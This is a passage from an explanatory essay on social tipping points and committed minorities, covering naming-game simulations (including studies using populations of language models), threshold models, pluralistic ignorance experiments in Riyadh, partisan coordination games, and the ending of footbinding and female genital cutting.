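(The values come in pairs because the extra partner in an even-numbered memory only creates ties.) Applied to societies, the table suggests that a long-established custom is harder to overturn than a recent one. It also suggests that nobody can predict the critical mass, because nobody knows a population's effective memory before a convention has been challenged.

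Baronchelli's primer reports critical masses between 10% and 40% when players differ in how strongly they are committed. *Analysis of the high dimensional naming game with committed minorities* (2015) found that a smaller minority is enough when everyone else is divided among many names. A minority facing one settled convention, as in Centola's groups, therefore needs to be larger.

*Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (Iacopini, Petri and colleagues, 2021) reports the lowest figures. Its simulated players meet in groups as well as pairs, based on records of who met whom, including data from wearable sensors in a French high school. In the original game, players who coordinate on a name always delete the alternatives. In this version, they delete them only with probability β and otherwise keep them. With β at 0.336, a single committed person among 327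 converted the entire school in 95% of the simulations. With β at 1, the same person made no progress.

Oddly, a minority does better when people are reluctant to change. In the original game, someone who has picked up the new name usually loses it the next time she agrees with a partner on the old one. If she is slow to delete names, she keeps the new one and can pass it on. The committed person never deletes it, so it has more chance to spread over time. However, when β was only 0.28, even a committed minority of 3% failed to bring about agreement, and both names stayed in use. This suggests that the lone dissenter at 0.336 overturned a convention that was already close to collapse.

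Very small minorities may also be enough to change a convention outside simulations. Iacopini and colleagues cite an analysis of changes in English and Spanish usage in which a committed minority of 0.3% prevailed. But changing a spelling takes almost no effort, and few people feel bound to defend the old one.

In most of the models so far, anyone can meet anyone. *Analytic Treatment of Tipping Points for Social Consensus in Large Random Networks* (Zhang, 2013) showed that the naming game's threshold shifts when each person has only a few contacts. Centola and colleagues found that in the learning model with twelve remembered partners, limiting contacts lowers the critical mass slightly, but it stays above 20%.

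*Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026) finds that movement makes a much larger difference. Its simulated people sit on a grid or a network and copy the practice most common among their neighbours, now and in the recent past. When committed people stayed in place, they had to make up about 25% of the population to tip the convention. When they could occasionally swap places with a neighbour, the required share fell roughly tenfold. Longer memories raised the required share, though each extra remembered step added less than the last.

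A smaller minority could also succeed if it had more time. Given long enough, the moving minority nearly always won, so Shymanski and colleagues measured how long it took. In their fitted formula, doubling the number of committed people cuts the time by almost two-thirds. But the majority in their model is easier to win over than most real ones, because it never tires of being canvassed, never punishes the canvassers and has no preference of its own. They acknowledge that the model leaves out values and sanctions.

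### Populations of language models

In the past two years researchers have also run the naming game with language models as the players. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli used three of Meta's Llama models and one version of Anthropic's Claude. Each agent's prompt contained the rules, the points for a match or a mismatch, and what had happened in its last few rounds, but did not mention a population. Groups of 24 agents nevertheless settled on a common name.

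To measure critical mass, the researchers gave every agent a memory of complete agreement on one of two letters, Q or M, and added agents that always chose the other. The critical mass depended heavily on which letter the population started with. Populations starting from scratch tended to settle on one "strong" letter, and replacing it took more committed agents than replacing the weak one. Across models and letters, the critical mass ranged from 2% in a population of Llama 3 agents to 67% in a population of Llama 2 agents, where committed agents were the majority. Llama 3.1 populations that began on the weak letter abandoned it without any committed agents.

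A single agent showed no sign of this preference. In 10,000 first moves, a Llama 3.1 agent chose M 50.8% of the time, which is consistent with chance. The imbalance appeared in how agents responded to their history. An agent that had said M to a partner's Q, and then Q to a partner's M, chose M next 85% of the time. When the letters in that history were swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Asymmetries like this one build up as agents meet partners who have been through the same process.

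In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) found that larger populations of LLM agents are more predictable. In small populations, early luck often decides which word wins. Beyond a certain size, populations that reach agreement always settle on the strong word, which may not be the one that individual agents favour. Given the pair "straight" and "gay", single Llama agents leaned towards "straight", while populations of six or more leaned towards "gay".

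In these populations, the critical mass depends on the direction of change. A committed 10% may be far more than enough to move a population from one convention to another but far too few to move it back. Knowing the size of the committed minority would help a forecaster little unless she also knew which convention was the strong one. It is unknown whether human conventions are lopsided in the same way, because the names used in Centola's experiment had all commonly won in earlier games.

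Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected in 2025 that none of this has to be emergent, because the language models may be reproducing a known result from their training data, which includes material on coordination games. When the two researchers showed a model the prompt, it identified a coordination game, recommended repeating whatever name had just succeeded, and predicted rapid convergence. They also argued that agreement is trivial when agents keep the last name that worked.

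In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answered that the advice would not produce the result. Every model they questioned assumed that it was playing against one partner. If all agents in a population stuck with their first successful name, different pairs would lock in different names and the population would never agree. Knowledge of the game also would not explain why Llama 3.1 populations gave up a convention they had already agreed on.

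The last point is the strongest evidence against the objection, because no textbook account of coordination describes players abandoning a working convention unprompted. But it also counts against using these populations as stand-ins for people. According to the reply, the tipping in these experiments matched predictions from human studies, but a range of 2% to 67% would match almost any prediction.

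In October 2026 Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, reported the effect of where the committed agents sit. They worked from tables recording how four models respond to every possible memory, which let them simulate 10,000 agents without querying a model each time. The agents chose between two words, from eleven pairs such as "old" and "young". In one type of network a few agents, the hubs, had many more connections than the rest. In another, connections were spread much more evenly. These are the median critical masses:

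| Position of the committed agents | Network with hubs | More even network |
|---|---|---|
| Best connected | 3% | 6% |
| Random | 16% | 13% |
| Least connected | 35% | 15% |

The positions ranked in the same order in every condition, but the committed share needed to tip a population varied widely around the medians. In some conditions the convention collapsed with nobody committed to the alternative, and in others at least 95% of the agents had to be committed. Populations were generally easier to tip on networks than with free mixing. Llama populations whose existing convention was a strong word were an exception, with a median share of 24% under free mixing and 31% on a network where every agent had four neighbours. All the models in these studies are at least a year old, so the exact percentages may not hold for current systems.

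The advantage of hubs probably carries over to people, since Passaro and colleagues point to earlier work on the ordinary naming game in which well-placed committed players were also far more effective. The two five-per-cent groups could therefore match in size and commitment but differ in how well connected their members are. If one consists of teachers, editors and popular neighbours and the other of recluses, the first may be above its critical mass and the second far below. An observer could in principle measure these connections today.

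### The 3.5% claim and the intolerant minority

Popular accounts often confuse critical mass with two other claims about small minorities. The first comes from the political scientist Erica Chenoweth, who worked with Maria Stephan to compile data on violent and nonviolent campaigns since 1900 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence. In a 2013 talk, Chenoweth reported that no campaign in the data had failed if at least 3.5% of the population actively took part at its peak. Activists have since treated 3.5% as a target.

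The 3.5% figure measures something different from critical mass. In the naming game, everyone outside the committed minority starts with the other convention. When 3.5% of a country is in the streets, many of those at home may already agree with them, and the crowd may be the visible part of a majority. The protesters are also opposing a government, which can fall when soldiers and officials stop obeying, even if no custom changes. And they don't have to be committed in the sense used here, because the figure counts people who turned out at the peak.

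Chenoweth has since added cautions, notably in a 2020 paper, *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*. The rule describes past campaigns and does not guarantee that future ones will succeed. At least two campaigns passed 3.5% and failed, in Brunei in 1962 and in Bahrain from 2011. Most successful nonviolent campaigns never reached it. People in the historical campaigns were also not aiming for 3.5%, and their turnout was backed by organisation and broad sympathy. A movement that gathers the same share of the population for one day without that backing may be less likely to succeed.

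The second claim comes from the essayist and former trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb. In *Skin in the Game* (2018), he argues that a tiny minority can impose its preference on everyone if the minority refuses to compromise and the majority does not mind. His best-known example is soft drinks. Very few Americans keep kosher, yet most drinks sold in the United States are kosher. People who keep kosher will not drink anything else, other people will drink either, and making one version for everyone costs manufacturers little.

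A minority's rule spreads mostly through goods and services that a whole group shares. If one person in a hundred has a strict dietary rule and these people are spread evenly through the population, a table of four will include at least one of them about 4% of the time, a party of 30 about 26% of the time, and a wedding of 200 about 87% of the time. If the permitted menu costs no more, a wedding caterer will serve it to everybody. Taleb states that the minority must be dispersed, since one that lives apart can have its own shops, and that accommodating it must cost little.

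This process does not tip a convention. The caterer accommodates the guest without waiting to see what other caterers do. The other guests do not come to expect anything new of one another, and most of them never learn that the food follows a rule. If the permitted menu became expensive, the caterer would go back to offering two menus.

Taleb extends the argument to moral values and thinks the most intolerant people in a society largely determine them. The argument fits some cases, such as an office that stops serving meat at meetings because two colleagues object, but it fits poorly where the minority's demand does not suit everyone because other people would have to give up something they value. Opponents of child marriage, for example, want families to forgo a match that those families consider advantageous and their neighbours expect, and a family that agrees bears the loss itself.

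## Thresholds and hidden support

Models of critical mass divide a population into committed people and everyone else, and mostly treat everyone else as alike. In a real town, one person will drop a custom as soon as a single neighbour has, another will wait for half the street, and a third will hold out until she is almost the last. A person's individual threshold is the share of others who must switch before that person will. The sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, showed that the outcome depends on exactly how thresholds vary within a group, and that the average threshold is of little use for predicting it.

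### One threshold in a hundred

Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before they join in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, the person with a threshold of 1 joins in, then the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

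If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins because everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters. One person riots instead of 100, although the average threshold has only risen from 49.50 to 49.51. A reporter would probably describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as respectable citizens watching a lone troublemaker. Granovetter concluded that "it is hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes."

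The general rule is

r(t + 1) = F(r(t)),

where r(t) is the share of people who have joined by step t, and F(x) is the share whose thresholds are x or lower. The process stops when F(r) equals r.

Evenly spaced thresholds are artificial, but a bell curve gives similar results. Suppose the average threshold in a crowd of 100 is 25. If the standard deviation is 12, the formula gives a riot of about four people. If it is 13, practically everyone joins. Granovetter put the jump at a standard deviation of about 12.2. The wider curve has a few more people with low thresholds, just enough to bring in those with slightly higher ones. Two societies could therefore give the same average answer to every survey question, yet one could keep its custom while the other abandoned it.

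Even crowds drawn from the same society could behave very differently. Granovetter considered a city in which 1% of people have each threshold from 0 to 99, with crowds of 100 gathering at random. About 37% of these crowds contain nobody who would start a riot. In roughly another 14%, exactly one person starts, but nobody has a threshold of 1, so nobody joins. About half of the crowds therefore produce at most one rioter, while another crowd from the same city might produce a large riot.

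Friendships can also change the result. A woman with a threshold of 50% would stay out of a riot if 48 of the 100 people in the crowd were rioting and all were strangers to her. But if she knows 20 of them, 15 of whom are rioting, and gives each friend double weight, the rioters count as 63 and the others as 57, so she joins. When Granovetter and his co-workers added friendships to the crowd in which everyone otherwise riots, the most common result was a single rioter.

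Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, found that part of this fragility comes from Granovetter's unrealistic assumption that people act exactly when their thresholds are met. They gave each person a small chance, averaging 3%, of acting too early, holding back or dropping out. This chance was highest when participation was close to the person's threshold. They simulated groups of 100 at the tipping point of Granovetter's bell curve of thresholds. Only about a quarter of the groups reached nearly full participation with exact thresholds, but all of them did within 25 steps when people made these small errors. Groups of 1,000 needed only ten steps, while groups of ten remained unpredictable.

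One missing threshold may therefore determine what happens in a committee or a village, but a large country has enough impulsive people to keep a cascade going. However, the same errors made outcomes less predictable in groups with too few instigators. These groups reliably stayed quiet when thresholds were exact, but with errors, someone occasionally started an unexpected cascade.

A cascade also need not reach everyone. *A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter's threshold model for social tipping* (Wiedermann, Smith and colleagues, 2020) divides people into three groups: those certain to act, those who never will, and those whose choice depends on others. If the first group has A people and the third has C, final participation is between A and A + C. Differences between people can thus help a change start and also stop it before it reaches everyone. *Tipping pro-environmental norm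 diffusion at scale* makes the second point about green behaviour, where models that assume identical preferences may make tipping look too easy.

### An experiment with changing preferences

*Predicting social tipping and norm change in controlled experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2021) tested a threshold model with 1,020 participants across 54 small societies. Most societies had 20 members. In each period, the software paired the members at random and each chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, and every society settled on it. Then the members' preferences switched one by one, in random order, until everyone would have earned more from green. All members knew how fast this would happen.

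Partners who chose different colours paid a penalty that rose with the number of people in the society choosing the other colour, so the first people to leave blue paid the most.

To find the tipping threshold, suppose that a share q of the others choose green. A player who prefers green gains b by choosing it. She mismatches with probability 1 − q if she chooses green and with probability q if she chooses blue. If each mismatch costs p, green is the better choice when

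b − p(1 − q) > −pq,

which simplifies to

q > 0.5 − 0.5b/p.

The result is the same if the penalty rises in proportion to the number of people on the other colour, up to a maximum of p. The expected penalties are then p(1 − q)² and pq², and their difference is still p(1 − 2q). The tipping threshold is 30% (0.5 − 0.2) when b/p is 0.4, and 43% (0.5 − 0.07) when b/p is 0.14.

This calculation is for a player who thinks that her own choice will not influence anyone. Others may go earlier because they hope to speed up the change. If a player believes that switching now will bring the change forward by γ rounds, her individual threshold is

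0.5 − 0.5(1 + γ)b/p.

She is willing to go first when this is zero or less. At a tipping threshold of 30%, she needs to believe that she will save 1.5 rounds, and at 43%, about six. Given the spread of beliefs that the researchers estimated from play, more than half of the players would go first at 30% and about 1% at 43%. The model therefore predicts an abrupt change in results at a threshold of about 35%, below which nearly every society should abandon blue and above which hardly any should.

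The table gives the results for all nine conditions, from Andreoni and colleagues' working paper of 2020.

| Condition | Tipping threshold | Societies that changed to green |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger benefit from green | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Players set the penalty | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Opinion poll | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Information about preferences | 43% | 4 of 6 |
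| Societies of ten people | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Reward for leading the change | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Faster feedback | 43% | 1 of 6 |

The published article gives the same overall success rate for the model, 96%. The three researchers' 2021 VoxEU column also matches the table on the two lower thresholds and on the societies that set their own penalties. It differs on one society, giving ten successes in the poll and information conditions combined, while the working paper gives nine.

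The 96% refers to the first four conditions, in which the model was right about 23 of 24 societies. The exception was the society that kept blue at a threshold of 23%. Half of these conditions had thresholds well below the predicted cut-off, and the experimenters set the incentives and so knew them exactly. The result is strong evidence that thresholds can determine whether a norm changes, at least in those circumstances.

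The other 30 societies are harder to forecast. Their tipping threshold was 43%, the same as in the baseline. No baseline society changed, but 16 of these 30 did. Andreoni and colleagues attribute these changes to a rise in γ, which they estimated from the players' behaviour. This is plausible, but it means that someone who knew only the benefits and penalties would have expected no change in any of the 30 societies and been wrong about just over half of them.

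The poll took place in period 14, when a clear majority was likely to prefer green. The result cannot have surprised the players much, since they already knew how quickly preferences were changing. The poll probably mainly changed what they expected of each other, because everyone saw the result and knew that everyone else had seen it too. Faster feedback on players' choices did not help. It showed would-be reformers how many others were still choosing blue, and they made fewer attempts at change than in the baseline.

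When players could set the penalties themselves, they usually set them too high for the norm to change. Players who still preferred blue chose high penalties first. Then players who preferred green did the same, especially after losing money on mismatches, apparently to end a costly transition. Most of these societies kept blue even though nearly all their members would have been better off with green.

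Unlike Centola's groups, this experiment had no confederates working for the researchers, so the instigators emerged from among the players. In separate tests, people who moved early were more tolerant of risk and less inclined to conform. Even where green won, the large majority of them would have earned more if everyone had chosen blue throughout. Offering a reward for leading the change produced a group of instigators in every society, but only three of the six tipped. The reward had little effect on the slightly more cautious people who had to move next, and they are as necessary to a cascade as the first movers.

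### Preference falsification and surprise

The players knew how preferences were changing, but people in real societies often misstate theirs. The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" for this. In his account, someone who dislikes a regime weighs the strain of pretending to support it against the punishment for speaking out. The punishment becomes less likely or less severe as more people speak out, so she will join the dissenters once their number reaches her threshold. That threshold can fall without anyone noticing.

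In Granovetter's second crowd, for example, two people have a threshold of 2. Suppose an official humiliates one of them and her threshold drops to 1. She says nothing and behaves as before. The next time someone breaks a window, all 100 people riot. No one could have observed any change in public opinion beforehand, and the woman herself did not know that her lower threshold had made a full riot possible.

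Kuran argued that revolutions therefore surprise even the people who lead them. The leaders may know that many people are unhappy, but they cannot know how many others must act before each one will join. In January 1917 Lenin told an audience in Zurich that his generation might not live to see the decisive battles of the coming revolution. The tsar abdicated less than two months later. Kuran also cited a 1990 survey in which 76% of East Germans said the previous year's revolution had taken them completely by surprise. The figure is striking because people are usually tempted in hindsight to claim they saw an event coming.

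Still, surprise alone does not prove hidden support. People may have changed their minds within a few weeks, or an outside event may have made protest safer for everyone at once. In Eastern Europe, Moscow had signalled that it would not send troops to save the governments. What people say afterwards is also unreliable because, as Kuran pointed out, supporters of a fallen regime have good reasons to claim that they always opposed it, which is preference falsification in the other direction. The best evidence of hidden support therefore comes from before a change.

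### Pluralistic ignorance in Saudi Arabia

In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) collected evidence of pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group privately hold an opinion but wrongly believe that most of the others hold the opposite one. They cite the earlier example of white Americans in 1968, most of whom greatly overestimated how many other whites supported racial segregation.

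Preference falsification is misrepresenting one's own views, while pluralistic ignorance is misjudging the views of others. Either can exist without the other. Citizens who fear the police may praise a dictator even though they all know that their neighbours hate him, and people may misjudge their neighbours simply because a subject never comes up. But falsification often causes pluralistic ignorance. Granovetter mentions delinquent boys whom the sociologist David Matza interviewed in the 1960s. Most of them did not think it right to break the law and did not particularly want to, but none could admit this without losing face, so each could judge the others' views only from their bravado.

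For anyone who wants to change a norm, it matters whether people hide their views because they misjudge what others think or because they fear the police. Publishing a survey can correct the misjudgment, but it will not make it safer to speak.

In October 2017 Bursztyn and colleagues brought together 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, in sessions of 30. The men in each session came from the same part of the city, and on average each knew 15 of the other 29. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The researchers then asked each man to guess how many others in the room had agreed, and offered a prize for the best guess. About three-quarters guessed too low.

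Half of the men, chosen at random, then saw the true figure for their session. All the men could choose between a small gift card and signing their wives up for a service that matched women with jobs. Of the men who had not seen the figure, 23% chose the service, compared with 32% of those who had. The increase came only from men who had underestimated the others' support.

The researchers telephoned the men three to five months later and reached about three-quarters of them. In the uninformed group, 6% said their wives had applied for a job outside the home and 1% said their wives had interviewed for one. In the informed group, the figures were 16% and 6%. The study was too small to show whether more of the wives had found such jobs, and the answers came from the husbands, who might have exaggerated.

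A second experiment observed women's choices directly instead of relying on husbands' reports. A survey company offered about 300 women a choice between making calls from home and interviewing people in shopping malls for 20% more pay. It told some of them, chosen at random, that 82% of young married men in a national survey had agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. This raised the share who chose the malls from 18% to about 33%, and the share who turned up for the work from 15% to about 26%.

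Most of these men and women already approved of women working, so few need have changed their opinion. They had learned what others thought, which in Bicchieri's terms changed their normative expectations, and some of them acted differently as a result. Many Saudi men said they rarely discussed the subject with male friends and relatives, and these men were the most mistaken about other people's views. The misperception may therefore have come as much from people not discussing the subject as from people pretending to disapprove.

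It is not entirely clear how much the 87% were endorsing, since a man can think that women should be allowed to work and still not want his own wife to. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a survey of students at King Saud University in Riyadh, largely reproduced the underestimation on the same two questions about women's work, but found markedly different patterns on three questions about how that work affects the family.

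### Measuring support and thresholds

An anonymous survey finds hidden support only if people trust it. Researchers who suspect that people will not answer honestly can use a list experiment. They give a random half of the sample a list of, say, three controversial statements and ask only how many each person agrees with. The other half get the same list with the sensitive statement added. Nobody reveals which statements they support. If the first group agrees with 1.7 statements on average and the second with 2.5, then about 80% of people must agree with the sensitive one.

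Bursztyn and colleagues used this method in a national online survey of about 1,500 men. Support for women's right to work outside the home was 80% in the list experiment and 82% when the men were asked directly, so they had evidently not changed their direct answers to please the researchers. Yet 92% underestimated how many others agreed. A forecaster could use such a gap between private and perceived support as a sign that a norm might change.

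But people can support a change and still wait for others to act first. In Riyadh, only about a third of the informed group signed their wives up, even after learning that most of the men around them approved of women working. Some wives may not have wanted a job, and some husbands may have preferred the gift card. Others may have been waiting until more of their neighbours' wives had jobs, but the survey did not measure this. Macy and Evtushenko describe an extreme case in which everyone has a threshold of 1, meaning they will act once one other person has. Everyone in the group is eager to act, and a survey would show overwhelming support, but they will wait indefinitely because nobody will go first.

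Asking people directly for their thresholds might not help, because they may not know them. A man in Riyadh could only guess how many wives on his street would have to take jobs before he would be comfortable with his own wife doing so, because he has never been in that position. Granovetter also stressed that a person's threshold depends on the situation. When police arrive, for instance, joining a riot becomes more dangerous, but some bystanders may become angry enough to join sooner. And people cannot judge precisely what share of a crowd has joined. Someone whose threshold is 17% may be unable to tell 15% from 20%, whereas in Granovetter's example a difference of one percentage point in one person's threshold decided the outcome.

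The alternative is to infer thresholds from behaviour. Granovetter reports that David Dozier tried this in 1977, using data on when women in 23 Korean villages first adopted family planning. The order in which women in a village adopted it is a rough guide to their thresholds. Dozier used 18 of the villages to work out how thresholds depended on the women's characteristics, then predicted what would happen in the other five. When the characteristics explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, his predictions were worse than those of ordinary statistical methods that ignored thresholds. When they explained more than half, his predictions were far better, and many were almost perfect. However, some of the characteristics behind these better predictions could be measured only after the women had begun to adopt family planning, so nobody could have used them to make a forecast.

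## Norms tied to identity and to harmful customs

The players in Damon Centola's experiment had no reason to care which name their group gave a face. But people care a great deal about most moral norms, and they may see following a norm as part of belonging to a family, a party or a nation. If moral norms nevertheless behave like laboratory conventions, a committed minority can tip them once it reaches critical mass; otherwise it may gain only the people it persuades one at a time.

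### Partisan symbols in a coordination game

Ehret, Constantino and colleagues (2022), in *Group identities can undermine social tipping after intervention*, tested how identity affected American partisans around the 2020 presidential election. They formed groups of twelve players, either all Republicans or all Democrats, though the players did not know this. In every round the software paired the players at random, and each pressed one of two buttons. Partners each earned 200 points if they pressed the same button and 50 if they pressed different ones, with 100 points worth a dollar.

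In some groups the buttons showed the symbols @ and #. In the others they showed the candidates in winning and losing poses, with Joe Biden triumphant on one button and Donald Trump on the other. The pictures did not affect the payoffs.

After 10 to 20 rounds, when most of a group was pressing the same button, the researchers changed the payoffs for a random half of the players. These players now earned 350 points for pressing the other button, whatever their partners did. *Group identities make social tipping unreliable*, the researchers' summary for general readers, explains that they chose such a large share "to be on the safe side". In a full group, a player with the old payoffs had eleven possible partners, six of them with the new payoffs. If all six switched, more than half of his possible partners would be pressing the other button, and he would earn more by switching too.

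The researchers measured the outcome as a spillover, which compares the number of people who finally adopt the new behaviour with the number who had a direct incentive to adopt it. If φ is the share of the group with the new payoffs and q is the share pressing the new button in the last round, the spillover is

(q − φ)/(1 − φ) when q is greater than φ, and

(q − φ)/φ otherwise.

The spillover is 1 if everyone ends up choosing the new button, 0 if the share who do equals the share given the new payoffs, and −1 if nobody does. For example, if half the group has the new payoffs and 80% end up choosing the new button, the spillover is 0.6.

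The average spillover was 0.69 with neutral symbols, or 69% of the maximum. With partisan pictures, it was slightly below zero (95% interval −0.38 to 0.06), so there was no sign of spillover.

| Share pressing the new button | Neutral symbols | Partisan pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Players with the new payoffs | 94% | 66% |
| Players with the old payoffs | 76% | 22% |

About a third of the partisans with the new payoffs gave up at least 150 points a round rather than press the picture of their opponent's victory. Because of their refusal, a player with the old payoffs would, on these figures, have met the new button in only about 46% of rounds. Even a player who cared only about money therefore had reason to stay with the old button, which paid him slightly more. The groups neither returned to their old norm nor reached a new one. Some players kept pressing each button, so mismatches continued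 to the end.

Before the payoffs changed, the pictures made agreement easier. Every Republican group quickly settled on Trump and every Democratic group on Biden, and Republican groups still chose Trump after the networks had called the election for Biden. Players who felt more hostile to the other side were also less likely to switch, but only when the buttons showed the pictures, which is good evidence that partisan feeling blocked the change. However, the players were strong partisans and the new norm symbolized the other side's triumph, a harder test than most reforms face. The experiment therefore shows that identity can stop a norm from tipping, but it can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

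A reform can become a symbol of the other side because of who proposes it. In Kenya's Meru District, a council of male community leaders outlawed female genital cutting in the 1950s. According to Ehret and colleagues, many people apparently saw the leaders as puppets of the colonisers, and the ban seemed to strengthen their commitment to cutting as a mark of their culture.

### How parties acquire their issues

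An issue may have become linked to a party by accident. In *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019) asked 2,271 Democrats and Republicans about 20 unfamiliar issues, such as whether to ban cryptocurrencies. They randomly divided participants into ten separate "worlds". In eight of these, participants could see which party had been more likely to agree with each statement so far, while in the other two they answered without this information.

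In the two worlds without influence, the parties did not differ significantly on any issue. In the other eight, they took opposite sides on many issues, but on 13 of the 20 issues, the party more likely to agree in one world was less likely to agree in another. In one world, most Democrats supported a statement about students' character that most Republicans opposed, while in four others the parties' positions were reversed.

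Much depended on who happened to answer first. The gap between the parties among the first ten people to answer had a correlation of 0.67 with the gap among everyone who followed, compared with 0.18 for the gap in the worlds without influence (another passage of the article gives 0.43). In a second experiment, 2,310 participants had to think about why a party might hold each view and could win $100 for predicting which party would agree. There, the gap among later participants correlated more strongly with the gap in the worlds without influence (0.69) than with the gap among the first ten (0.42). Who happens to answer first therefore seems to matter most when people follow their party without thinking much about the issue. Macy and colleagues deliberately chose issues on which few people had settled views, and they accept that religious and ideological commitments shape opinions on subjects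 such as reproductive rights.

The observer of the two five-per-cent groups may expect one of them to win because its allies belong to a party that has won most recent cultural disputes. But these results suggest that its cause may have ended up with that party only because a few of the party's members spoke first. If different members had spoken first, the same people might have opposed it. She therefore can't infer much from the group's allies about how attractive its cause would be to someone who met it without a party label.

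The first answers may still help a forecaster predict what happens next. Within a single world of the experiment by Macy and colleagues, they predicted which party would support an issue later. If the cause has become identified with one party, the experiment by Ehret and colleagues suggests that many members of the other will resist it even when they would gain by joining. Such a minority could grow quickly to half the population and then stop. Neither experiment tested this directly, and Macy and colleagues studied the gap between the parties rather than total support.

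### Footbinding

Footbinding in China is the classic example of a harmful custom that a minority tipped. A mother usually began binding her daughter's feet when the girl was between five and eight. She bent the four smaller toes under the foot and kept it tightly wrapped day and night, to produce a foot about four inches long. The first six to ten years were extremely painful, and perhaps one girl in ten died.

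Mackie (1996), in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, argues that footbinding was a convention of the marriage market. Parents who thought it cruel still bound their daughters' feet because they expected no respectable family to accept a daughter-in-law with unbound feet. No family could abandon the custom alone. Influential Chinese scholars condemned footbinding throughout the nineteenth century with no apparent effect.

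In Mackie's account, the reformers succeeded once they organised families to give up footbinding together. In 1874 missionaries founded a society for their converts, whose members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. The idea of a pledge came from American campaigners against alcohol. A Chinese society founded in Shanghai in 1897 eventually had 300,000 members.

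The promise about sons was essential because it gave the members' daughters someone to marry. Mackie distinguishes two thresholds for the size of such a society. At the smaller, k, members are better off than if they had all continued footbinding, even though they have fewer families to choose from. At the larger, t, families outside the society also do better to stop, and the custom tips. Between k and t the society can survive, and its members have a reason to recruit because each new family gives them more possible matches. Publicity about the harm of binding lowers t, perhaps far enough that the existing society is large enough to tip the custom.

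Families who took the pledge could match with one another, which avoided the problem that made the smaller minorities fail in Centola's experiment. People in that experiment had to match partners from the whole group, so those who tried the new name kept returning to the old one.

Mackie relies partly on the speed of the change as evidence. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Peking, the share of females with bound feet fell from 99% in 1889 to 94% in 1899 and to zero in 1919. (The figures presumably refer to girls reaching the age for binding, since older women could not regain natural feet.) He also doubts that footbinding simply faded as family life became more modern. It ended in the cities between about 1895 and 1912, yet parents still arranged more than half of urban marriages between 1900 and 1938.

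The anthropologists Hill Gates and Laurel Bossen attribute the end of footbinding to the decline of hand labour. They argue that binding kept young girls sitting at work such as spinning, which brought in money or goods, and that families lost a reason to bind when cheap factory products made this work less valuable. Mackie reports that the women Gates interviewed almost never remembered direct propaganda against footbinding. Marriage and handicrafts could both have been motives, and UCSF's *The Neglected Consequences of Foot-Binding* (2020) describes recent studies as pointing to both.

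Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips (2018), in *Economic correlates of footbinding*, tested part of the labour explanation using interviews with more than 7,000 elderly women from 12 inland provinces. Women who had done handicraft work as girls, especially for sale or wages, were more likely to have had bound feet. Hearing of a ban on footbinding as girls made no difference. Earlier research on the same women found that, for most of them, binding did not significantly affect whether they married or whether they married into a better-off household, though many had believed it would.

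The mistaken belief that foot-binding helped daughters to marry is compatible with a convention, because parents will conform as long as they expect a penalty for not doing so. It is harder for Mackie to explain why the belief apparently outlasted the custom. If mothers stopped binding while they still thought it would help their daughters to marry, they cannot have stopped because they expected something different of other families. However, most of the women interviewed were the daughters, and their mothers may have thought differently.

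The sample also comes from rural inland areas, where footbinding ended decades later than on the coast and in the cities, and it includes very few women from elite families. Mackie and Gates may therefore each be right about different parts of China. Mackie regards the two explanations as complementary and sees signs in Gates's work that the societies influenced villages indirectly. The speed of the change is consistent with both explanations. Gates agrees that footbinding ended quickly wherever it ended, and a new source of cheap cloth could eliminate a whole county's reason for binding within a few years.

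If the labour explanation holds for the villages, the reformers were right about footbinding and their view prevailed, but they did not cause most of the change there. A forecaster would then have needed to track the price of yarn as well as the reformers' membership and commitment.

### Female genital cutting

Mackie wanted to use the Chinese case to help end female genital cutting, which means removing or injuring part of a girl's external genitals for non-medical reasons. In its most severe form, infibulation, the cutter also closes most of the wound, leaving a small opening. The practice has no known health benefits and can cause infection, infertility and death.

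He argued that cutting was also a convention of the marriage market. In a 1980 survey of 110 Somali university students, 60% of the women and 58% of the men wanted to abolish it, yet 66% of the women and 50% of the men planned it for their own daughters. In one village in northern Sudan, families switched from infibulation to a less severe form around 1969. Afterwards, some infibulated women remained unmarried while their younger sisters and cousins, who had undergone the milder operation, found husbands. This is fairly direct evidence that the requirement for marriage in that village had changed.

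Mackie recommended pledges like those of the Chinese societies. In 1998 he learned that villagers in Senegal, beginning with Malicounda, had come up with the same method without knowing of his article. He later wrote that the pledge there had "succeeded unequivocally" and was spreading to other villages. Development agencies came to rely heavily on such public declarations.

Efferson, Vogt and colleagues (2015), in *Female genital cutting is not a social coordination norm*, put the theory behind these programmes into a simple model. A successful marriage is worth b to each family, and cutting a daughter costs her family c, which is less than b. A marriage succeeds only if both families follow the same practice. When a share p of families cuts, the average payoff is

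pb − c for a family that cuts, and (1 − p)b for one that does not.

Cutting is the better choice when

p > (b + c)/2b.

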